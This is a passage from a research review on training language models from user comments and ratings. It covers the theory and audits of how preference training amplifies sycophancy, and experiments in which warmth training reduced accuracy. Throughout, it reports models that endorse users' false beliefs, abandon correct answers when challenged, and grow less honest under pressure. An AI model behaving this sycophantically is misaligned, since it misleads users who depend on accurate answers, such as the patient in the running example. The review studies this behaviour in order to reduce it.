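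Weak agreement also makes the 34% harder to interpret. The judge preferred the large model's comment-informed revision in 32.5% of all real pairs, and in 34.0% of the pairs where, according to the verdicts, only that revision had fixed the problem. The second figure should be much higher than the first, so either the judge could barely recognise these fixes or many of the verdicts were wrong.

In real conversations, the AI judge preferred the revision that the large model wrote using the comment in 27.2% of all pairs. With planted errors, it preferred that revision in 54.6% of the pairs where the revision should always have won. AI judges therefore do miss genuine corrections, but the figure from real conversations may exaggerate how often.

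### Training directly on the next message

Other teams have had more success with training than Liu and colleagues did. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't generate a new reply at all. Their method goes through the original reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates the token's probability twice, with and without the user's next message in view. The training signal for each token is

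A = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one of the paper's examples, a user who has received a draft email asks for "a formal, professional tone". Informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" then become less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "Hey" fell from 30% to 3%. A would be log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, and training would make the word less likely in similar emails. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns little from it.

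Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier team had selected for signs of feedback. The model's scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five tests. When they trained it on a random sample of conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and the score for maths and coding fell by 0.6 points.

Selection mattered even more for Jin and colleagues, who trained a Llama model to prefer rewrites guided by users' comments to the replies those users had objected to. The model gained 23.4 points on a test in which an AI judge stood in for the user when a reward model had filtered out poor rewrites, but only 2.5 points without the filter. This supports the view that raw comments are noisy. However, if automatic scorers overlook real corrections, such a filter may also discard some of the best rewrites.

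The comments helped beyond the effect of the filtering. The judge preferred replies from the model trained on comment-guided rewrites to the original ChatGPT replies 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites from scratch. The two models scored within about a point of each other on two standard tests that ignore the individual user, so the comments seem to have helped mostly with what particular users wanted.

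### Separating corrections from personal wishes

If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta shouldn't automatically get a vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each real comment would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% of the comments as general, and only those went into the experiment. A human annotator checked a sample of 165 decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

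A single comment can contain both kinds of request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each comment into parts and treat the parts differently. Suppose the potassium patient's medication list was in the prompt, and she replies: "You left out my lisinopril. Could you use an analogy? And when does the pharmacy close?"

The method would probably label the first part a "Fix", something that every good answer to her question needs. Fixes are used to train the model's default behaviour, with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' technique. The analogy is a "Spec", an optional refinement. Specs train a separate add-on that reads the request and the draft reply, then either leaves the draft alone or proposes a small edit. The question about the pharmacy is a "Null", a new request that contains no feedback on the old reply.

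In a collection based on WildChat, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of comment parts Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. The Fix share is well below 47.9%, but Li and colleagues counted parts instead of whole comments and used a stricter test.

They compared their method with training on the whole comment:

| Qwen3-8B | Following instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
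|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Trained on whole comments | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Trained selectively | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

The middle row contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues, who reported gains on all three tests with the same starting model and the same basic method. Li and colleagues used a different sample of conversations and ran the rival method themselves, and either could explain the reversal. The best evidence for separating Fix and Spec parts comes from Li and colleagues' own study. When they sent both through the same training route, the score for following instructions was only 82.9, barely above the untrained model's.

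Sorting comments doesn't establish that they are true. The labeling model is given the original request and one part of the comment, but no outside evidence. If a user confidently supplied a false correction, the model could label it a Fix unless it could already recognize the error. The selectively trained model's knowledge score stayed flat, which suggests that the training neither broadly damaged accuracy nor improved it.

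### What a comment adds to a bare rating

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the simulated comments said. The small model fixed 49.2% of planted errors with no comment, 59.5% after a bare "wrong", 65.9% when the comment named the problem, and 80.8% when it gave the solution. A bare "wrong" carries about as much information as a thumbs-down, and for both the small and large models it provided about a third of the benefit of a comment that gave the solution.

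Even a comment that doesn't give the solution may help a model learn to reason. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution looked wrong, using errors that people had marked. After the model trained on rewrites guided by these comments, its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They don't report a comparison with rewrites from scratch on these tests, so some of the gain may have come from the rewriting.

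Users can't comment on what they don't know, though. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), very small models served simulated customers by day and trained each night on the conversations that had apparently gone well. A separate model chose those conversations based on the customers' reactions. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for a change it had made wrongly or not at all. The separate model read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures.

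After 30 days, the larger model's completion rate on its test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so misplaced thanks probably explain only part of the fall. Better models might take longer to decline under such training, but the information would still be missing. The potassium patient who writes "thanks, that's a relief" is in the same position as these customers.

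In Kongsilp's shopping test, the simulated customers knew whether they had got what they wanted, but some responded politely even when they hadn't. An early version of the reaction-reading model classified messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of the five shopping models that relied on it almost completely stopped buying after learning from one to three such messages on the first night.

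### Comments about tone and empathy

Evidence that comments help models fix factual and logical errors doesn't readily apply to tone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the real comments, their instructions gave "I don't like your tone" as an example of an irrelevant one. That rule makes sense for a study of objective errors, but it would also exclude a patient's complaint that a message about her biopsy was brusque, even if most patients would have felt the same.

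Models can learn a style from comments. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise, casual replies suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies more than 85% of the time. One model played both the user and the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether real readers would have liked the replies.

Comments may also push tone in a different direction from ratings. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classified 84.5% as preferring serious, formal and professional replies and only 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. In contrast, training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot bubblier. This may be entirely because the two groups used their chatbots for different things, but people may also be more likely to tap a heart when a message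 is warm and to write a comment when a work email sounds too chatty.

None of these experiments tested comments about empathy. Someone who comments "that felt cold" points out a problem without saying how to fix it, and there is no original correct answer to compare the revision with. The person who complained, or someone in a similar situation, can best judge whether a new version feels warmer.

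## Theory and data audits: when ratings favour agreement over accuracy

Comments can identify a mistake, but developers still do much of their training on simpler records of which replies people preferred. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this training could make a model more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) will have this effect. Other researchers have audited real preference data for signs of the same problem, or tested models before and after preference training. They mostly found a weaker effect than the theory might suggest, and it varies a lot between datasets and models.

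### How training enlarges a difference in reward

Suppose the patient with high potassium writes, "It's just the bananas I eat, isn't it?", and she is wrong. Before preference training, the model agrees with her 40% of the time and corrects her 60%. The reward model scores every reply that agrees with her 1.0 and every reply that corrects her 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with its usual penalty for straying from the starting model, in which

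new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 2, each endorsing reply gets a weight of e², or 7.39, and each correcting reply gets e¹, or 2.72. The endorsing replies then total 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and the correcting replies total 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, so Z is 4.59. The trained model endorses the false belief 2.96 / 4.59 = 64% of the time.

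The paper's first theorem generalises this to any behaviour. The change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance between that behaviour and e^(β × reward), measured over the starting model's replies and divided by Z. The covariance is positive when the behaviour is more common among replies with high weights. With only two kinds of reply, the change comes to

p × (1 − p) × (average weight of endorsing replies − average weight of correcting replies) / Z

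where p is the starting rate of endorsement. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.59 = 0.244, which is the rise from 40% to 64%.

Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the reward has less effect on a model that already answers correctly almost every time. If the starting model endorsed the banana theory only 1% of the time, the same reward and the same β would raise that to 2.7%.

When training is weak (β is small), sycophancy rises if endorsing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. As training gets stronger, the result depends more on the highest-scoring replies of each kind and can reverse. Suppose endorsing replies always score 1, nine in ten corrections are clumsy and score 0, and the rest are excellent and score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so at β = 0.5 endorsement rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 2, most replies are excellent corrections, and endorsement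 falls to 11%.

### Choosing the best of several replies

An operator can also use a reward model without changing the writing model's parameters. In best-of-N selection, the writing model drafts N replies and the operator sends the one with the highest score. In the original example, where every endorsing reply outscores every correcting one, the patient gets a correction only if all the drafts are corrections. With four drafts, the chance of that is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so she gets an endorsement 87% of the time.

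| Endorses the false belief at the start | After training at β = 2 | Best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 34% |
| 40% | 64% | 87% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, but with a reply's rank in place of its weight. The size of the gap between scores therefore does not matter. The last column would be the same if the scores were 0.51 and 0.50, as long as every endorsing reply still scored higher. In practice, replies also vary in detail, length and style, and these differences would often outweigh a tiny advantage for agreement.

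Because best-of-four selection depends only on how ratings rank the candidates, it can shift endorsement in the opposite direction from training. With the clumsy and excellent corrections described above, selection would raise endorsement to about 70%, while training at β = 2 lowers it to 11%.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

A gap in reward must exist before training can enlarge it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the endorsing reply about 62% of the time. So a fairly mild preference for agreement is enough to produce the example's rise to 64%, or to 87% with four drafts.

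Shapira and colleagues use only comparisons between a reply that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. For each pair, they calculate the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the endorsing reply, then average these log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of reply. A positive average means that weak training will increase sycophancy on that prompt.

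The type of reply that wins most comparisons can have the lower average reward, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided defeats. If nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth won only 2% of the time, raters would choose the endorsing reply in 54% of comparisons, but endorsing replies would have a slightly lower average reward than corrections.

Real preferences won't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The paper therefore gives a bound that guarantees a positive gap if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough, which is equivalent to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time.

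This bias favours whatever the user believes. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts could still contain it if raters preferred left-wing answers for left-wing users and right-wing answers for right-wing users.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

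λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of endorsing replies / average weight of correcting replies)

or zero if that would be negative. In the banana example, λ is ½ × ln(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from people's preferences.

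The penalty only prevents an increase, though, so the model in the example would still endorse the false belief 40% of the time. It also requires software that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and somebody has to know which beliefs are false. That seems feasible for common misconceptions, but checking a claim about one patient's potassium would require her chart. The paper doesn't test the penalty in training, although it cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

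### Whether reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models have the gap. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate. They then scored the replies with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

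The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so they favoured correction on most prompts. When the researchers used best-of-N selection on another model's replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% is a rough figure. The researchers acknowledge that they used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so the agreeing ones may also have been more encouraging or less hedged. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception.

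*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on five reward models, including some of the best public ones. It kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The worst result, from an older model, partly reflects general unreliability, since that model chose the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user had suggested it. A newer model with a rate of 58% is a clearer case of favouring agreement, because it chose correctly suggested answers 99.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues also tried removing the direction in the reward models' internal activity associated with agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as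 less agreement with right ones.

### What human comparisons reward

The idea that human preferences encourage sycophancy comes in large part from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which predates the study of Claude's thumbs ratings. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

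Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response crowdworkers would choose. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

The effects on models were also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 for best-of-N selection, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

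They also tested replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, perhaps partly because it scores explanations above bare statements. The sycophantic reply usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

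### When agreement was warranted

A preference for agreement is harmless if the user is right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether agreement was warranted. They used Gemini 3 Flash to label the claims in users' messages as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

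The audit covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, contains choices by annotators in five countries. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in agreeableness (points) | Gap in unwarranted agreement (points) |
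|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred the more agreeable reply on average, but most of this preference had little to do with unwarranted agreement. Preferred replies were also less likely to contradict a user who was right, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is probably a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

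The gap in agreeableness was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions:

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

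The +23.4 is the most worrying number in the audit. It means Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred validation of moral claims that the grader considered invalid, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. The exact size is uncertain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error in a category near that minimum would be about 15 points either way.

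Voters' preferences also depended on the user's manner. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply (−3.5). Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap in agreeableness was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

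These results all rely on an AI grader. It matched human labels about 92% of the time on two sets of examples, but when two other models graded the same replies, their judgments of unwarranted agreement matched its own only 71% and 78% of the time. The overall gaps in agreeableness stayed positive with all three graders. If the grader's mistakes were random, they would make real gaps look smaller, so the +2.0 and +2.3 may be underestimates.

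### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

Audits of preference data can't establish how sycophantic a model already was before it was trained on that data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user argued back, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

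The table gives sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Echoing opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

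Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy in these models was present before preference training. The largest increase late in training came after preference training, when reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's echoing of opinions.

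The advice test counts emotional validation as sycophancy, and the score for emotional validation was among those that rose most during supervised fine-tuning. Some of that rise could be a model learning to respond kindly to people who ask for help. The test of abandoned answers doesn't have this problem.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. They argue that supervised fine-tuning therefore exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

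That comparison is less convincing than the test scores. High-scoring text often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly capture pleasantness. More importantly, preference training uses the difference between chosen and rejected replies, and the chosen replies scored higher in all three model families. A small dataset that consistently rewards higher-scoring replies could therefore have more effect than a large one that merely contains them.

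Preferences may also have influenced the model earlier, during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning data. A small model could learn from that data to agree too readily before it saw any preference pairs.

### Believing a claim and giving way to an objection

Studies of when sycophancy starts contradict each other partly because they measured different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated how 13 versions of five open models behave in two situations. In the first, the user puts a wrong answer in the question, as the patient does when she asks whether it's just the bananas. In the second, the model answers correctly and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

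For claims in the question, Yao and colleagues measured, in log-odds, how strongly the model favoured its own answer beforehand (its lead) and how much the claim reduced that lead (the push). With invented numbers, a model that has a lead of 1 before training changes its answer after a push of 1.5. If training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look less easily influenced, although the claim moved it twice as far.

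The models already deferred to such claims before any fine-tuning. For example, a professor's opinion moved them more than that of a stranger who was nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the same source still had more influence on later versions. Fine-tuning and later training made the models much firmer in their answers, and in several model families also increased the influence of credible sources.

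Models mostly began giving way to objections later in training. When asked only "Are you sure?", the starting models largely kept their correct answers, while every later version gave way more often than its starting model. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the later versions abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

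Yang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their starting models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. But their rebuttals escalated to include justifications and citations, which give a model more reason to change its answer than a bare "Are you sure?" They also judged free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues scored single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Those answers are easier to measure cleanly but less like the way an operator's chatbot would answer a patient.

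### Neutral data that still increased sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 on questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model gave in to these challenges 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

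The pairs contained no obvious reason for this, and an ordinary audit would have judged the dataset good. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one exchange, and the researchers found none in which a model wrongly gave in. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

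The explanation seems to be that, in half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen reply and a very small one wrote every rejected reply. The large model was better overall, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. Training OLMo 3 to write more like the large model and less like the small one apparently improved its writing but also made it more likely to give way.

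Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. OLMo 3 gave way 0.6% of the time when they trained it with the small model's replies as the chosen ones, compared with 35% when they trained it on the same pairs with the original labels. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the rates at which the two models in each pair gave way explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

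Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help, which suggests the signal was spread thinly through the dataset. Taking the chosen and rejected replies from a varied pool of models worked better. Tülu 3's developers had done this, and the model's rate of giving way fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

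### Fitting the theory and the audits together

The theory predicts that preference training increases sycophancy when agreement with false beliefs gets a higher reward than correction, and decreases it when agreement gets a lower one. If reward models score correction higher on most prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found, then a mix of rises and falls like that in the three small models is unsurprising. The effect depends on the total reward, which fits OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check.

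Even so, the small gaps in human preference data aren't necessarily safe. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred reply contained unwarranted agreement, and in 8.8%, only the other reply did. When the replies differed in this way, voters chose the one with unwarranted agreement about 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.21 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training at β = 2 would then raise endorsement of the banana theory from 40% to about 51%. The same calculation with the Community Alignment figures gives only about 41%. This calculation ignores everything else that differed between the replies, and β = 2 is an invented value, but it shows how much the choice of raters could matter.

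OLMo 3 is a harder case for the theory. The formula for the trained model still applies, because direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution. But the step from raters' preferences to reward assumes that raters compared agreeing and correcting replies to the same kind of prompt. OLMo 3's data contained almost no examples of users challenging a correct answer, so its behaviour on such prompts depended on how it generalised from others. An operator's audit can therefore find no preference for agreement in the data, and training on that data can still make the model more sycophantic. Testing the trained model is safer than relying on a data audit.

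The results from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are also weak evidence about human approval. According to Blank and colleagues, AI systems wrote the replies in both models' preference data, and either an AI judge or a fixed rule about which model was better determined which reply counted as preferred. The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* fairly describes that training stage in three small models, but the results don't show that training on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is equally harmless.

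### Why recipients' thumbs and flags may differ from annotators' choices

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. If that person holds a false belief, she may prefer a reply that endorses it because it seems true to her. A third-party rater might share the misconception, but often won't. Sharma and colleagues expected their crowdworkers' feedback to be more reliable because the crowdworkers had not themselves stated the misconceptions they judged.

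None of these studies tested the conjecture directly. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with it, since the voters there were real users of the site and showed by far the strongest preference for validating invalid moral claims. But they also asked different questions from the people in the other datasets and were more often hostile to disagreement, so who wrote the prompt may explain little of the gap.

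Annotators also usually see two replies side by side, so if only one mentions lisinopril, they can notice that the other leaves it out. A recipient who gives a thumbs-up has typically seen only one reply. She may be satisfied with an endorsement she would have rejected if she had seen the alternative.

Single ratings can also lead a reward model to favour agreement even if nobody likes flattery. Suppose most people who state a belief are right, and they tap thumbs-up when a reply agrees with them because it is correct and useful. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to score agreement highly, even for the minority of users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about comparisons, but a comparison at least holds the user's message fixed. With single ratings, the message varies too, so the reward model has to distinguish good replies from easy questions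 without that control.

Flags could counteract some of this, because an operator can use them to lower a reply's reward. They would reduce sycophancy if recipients flagged false agreement more often than unwelcome corrections. That seems doubtful, since people can object to a correction at once but can't flag an error they haven't noticed. An operator could measure the difference by collecting messages that contain a known false belief and comparing how often recipients flagged replies that endorsed it with how often they flagged replies that corrected it.

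## Laboratory training experiments: what happens to accuracy when models are trained for warmth or approval

Laboratory experiments can directly test what a model would have learned from a different training target, which an audit of preference data can't show. Most of these experiments found some loss of accuracy or honesty, but researchers disagree about how much of that loss comes from warmth itself.

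### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The rewrites had to sound warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping the same meaning and facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: two sizes of Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models' replies seemed warmer.

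The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK disinformation | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which does not accurately describe the results on plain questions.

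The gap was wider when the user seemed vulnerable. The researchers added a sentence to each question to express a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

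False beliefs also widened the gap between the warm models and the originals. When the user added a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), both made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. When the user also added an emotional sentence, the gap was 12.1 points. A patient who writes that she feels awful about her potassium and is sure it's just the bananas is in roughly this position. However, many of the emotional sentences were unrelated to the question, such as feeling down about everything and then asking whether the Earth is flat. Real patients are usually upset about what they are asking about, and models may handle that differently.

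### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. They also scored about the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, except for the smallest Llama, whose score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

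In the most convincing check, the researchers trained the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' loss of accuracy, the cold models should have lost accuracy too.

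But a cold rewrite isn't a neutral one, since a direct style may itself help a model commit to the right answer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by training on the original replies with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. Other copies learned from warm rewrites, or from rewrites whose tone depended on the topic. These are the averages over the three models:

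| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual tests caused the drop. That explanation looks right for these small models.

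This objection is weaker for the larger models. The only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge was also the smallest, and it had no cold counterpart. Shi and colleagues also used about five times as much exposure to conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so one would expect more general damage.

Their sycophancy test also had little room to detect harm, because the three models resisted the user's view only about 5% of the time before any training and could hardly get worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects when users stated false beliefs. They measured these effects in free-form replies, which give a model more opportunity to soften a correction than multiple-choice answers do.

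The two studies' findings on sadness also differ. Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions and found that the untrained Llama's accuracy fell by 14 points when the sentence was sad, with the model sometimes referring the user to crisis support instead of answering. A version trained on warm replies to a different set of questions lost only 5 points. Its training on medical questions may explain the smaller drop, but the result shows that warmth training doesn't always make a model more sensitive to a user's distress.

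Testing a neutral control for the larger models on questions that contain false beliefs would do most to settle the dispute. Until then, it seems likely that warmth reduces accuracy when a user is wrong, but unlikely that it accounts for all the errors in small models.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues also tried to avoid the mismatch. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, mostly on the same kinds of task as the tests, and trained one copy of each model on uniformly warm answers. Average scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than about a point.

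This is the best evidence that a model can learn a warm style without losing facts, but honesty under pressure fell in all three models when they were trained to be warm in every conversation, from an average of 50% to 35%. Adaptive copies, which learned to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm only in emotional conversations, averaged 52%. The honesty test has only 125 prompts, so the figures for single models are rough, but the uniformly warm copy scored lower than the adaptive one in all three models.

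It is also unclear how much warmer the models became. Their average empathy score for counselling replies fell from 3.66 to 3.60, but on separate everyday and factual questions, the uniformly warm copies usually scored highest for empathy on six other automatic measures. The training may have changed how the models answered ordinary questions more than how they answered people in distress.

Prompts produced a similar trade-off. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Shi and colleagues compared a plain prompt that banned emotional language with one that put accuracy first and warmth second, and with the very warm prompt from the earlier study:

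| Llama 8B | Plain | Accuracy first | Very warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.78 | 4.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 80% | 58% |
| MedQA | 55% | 59% | 43% |

Answers were better with the slightly warm prompt, probably because it also told the model not to agree with wrong claims. The very warm prompt greatly lowered both factual scores but raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. GPT-4o-mini became less accurate in mathematics under the same prompt, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

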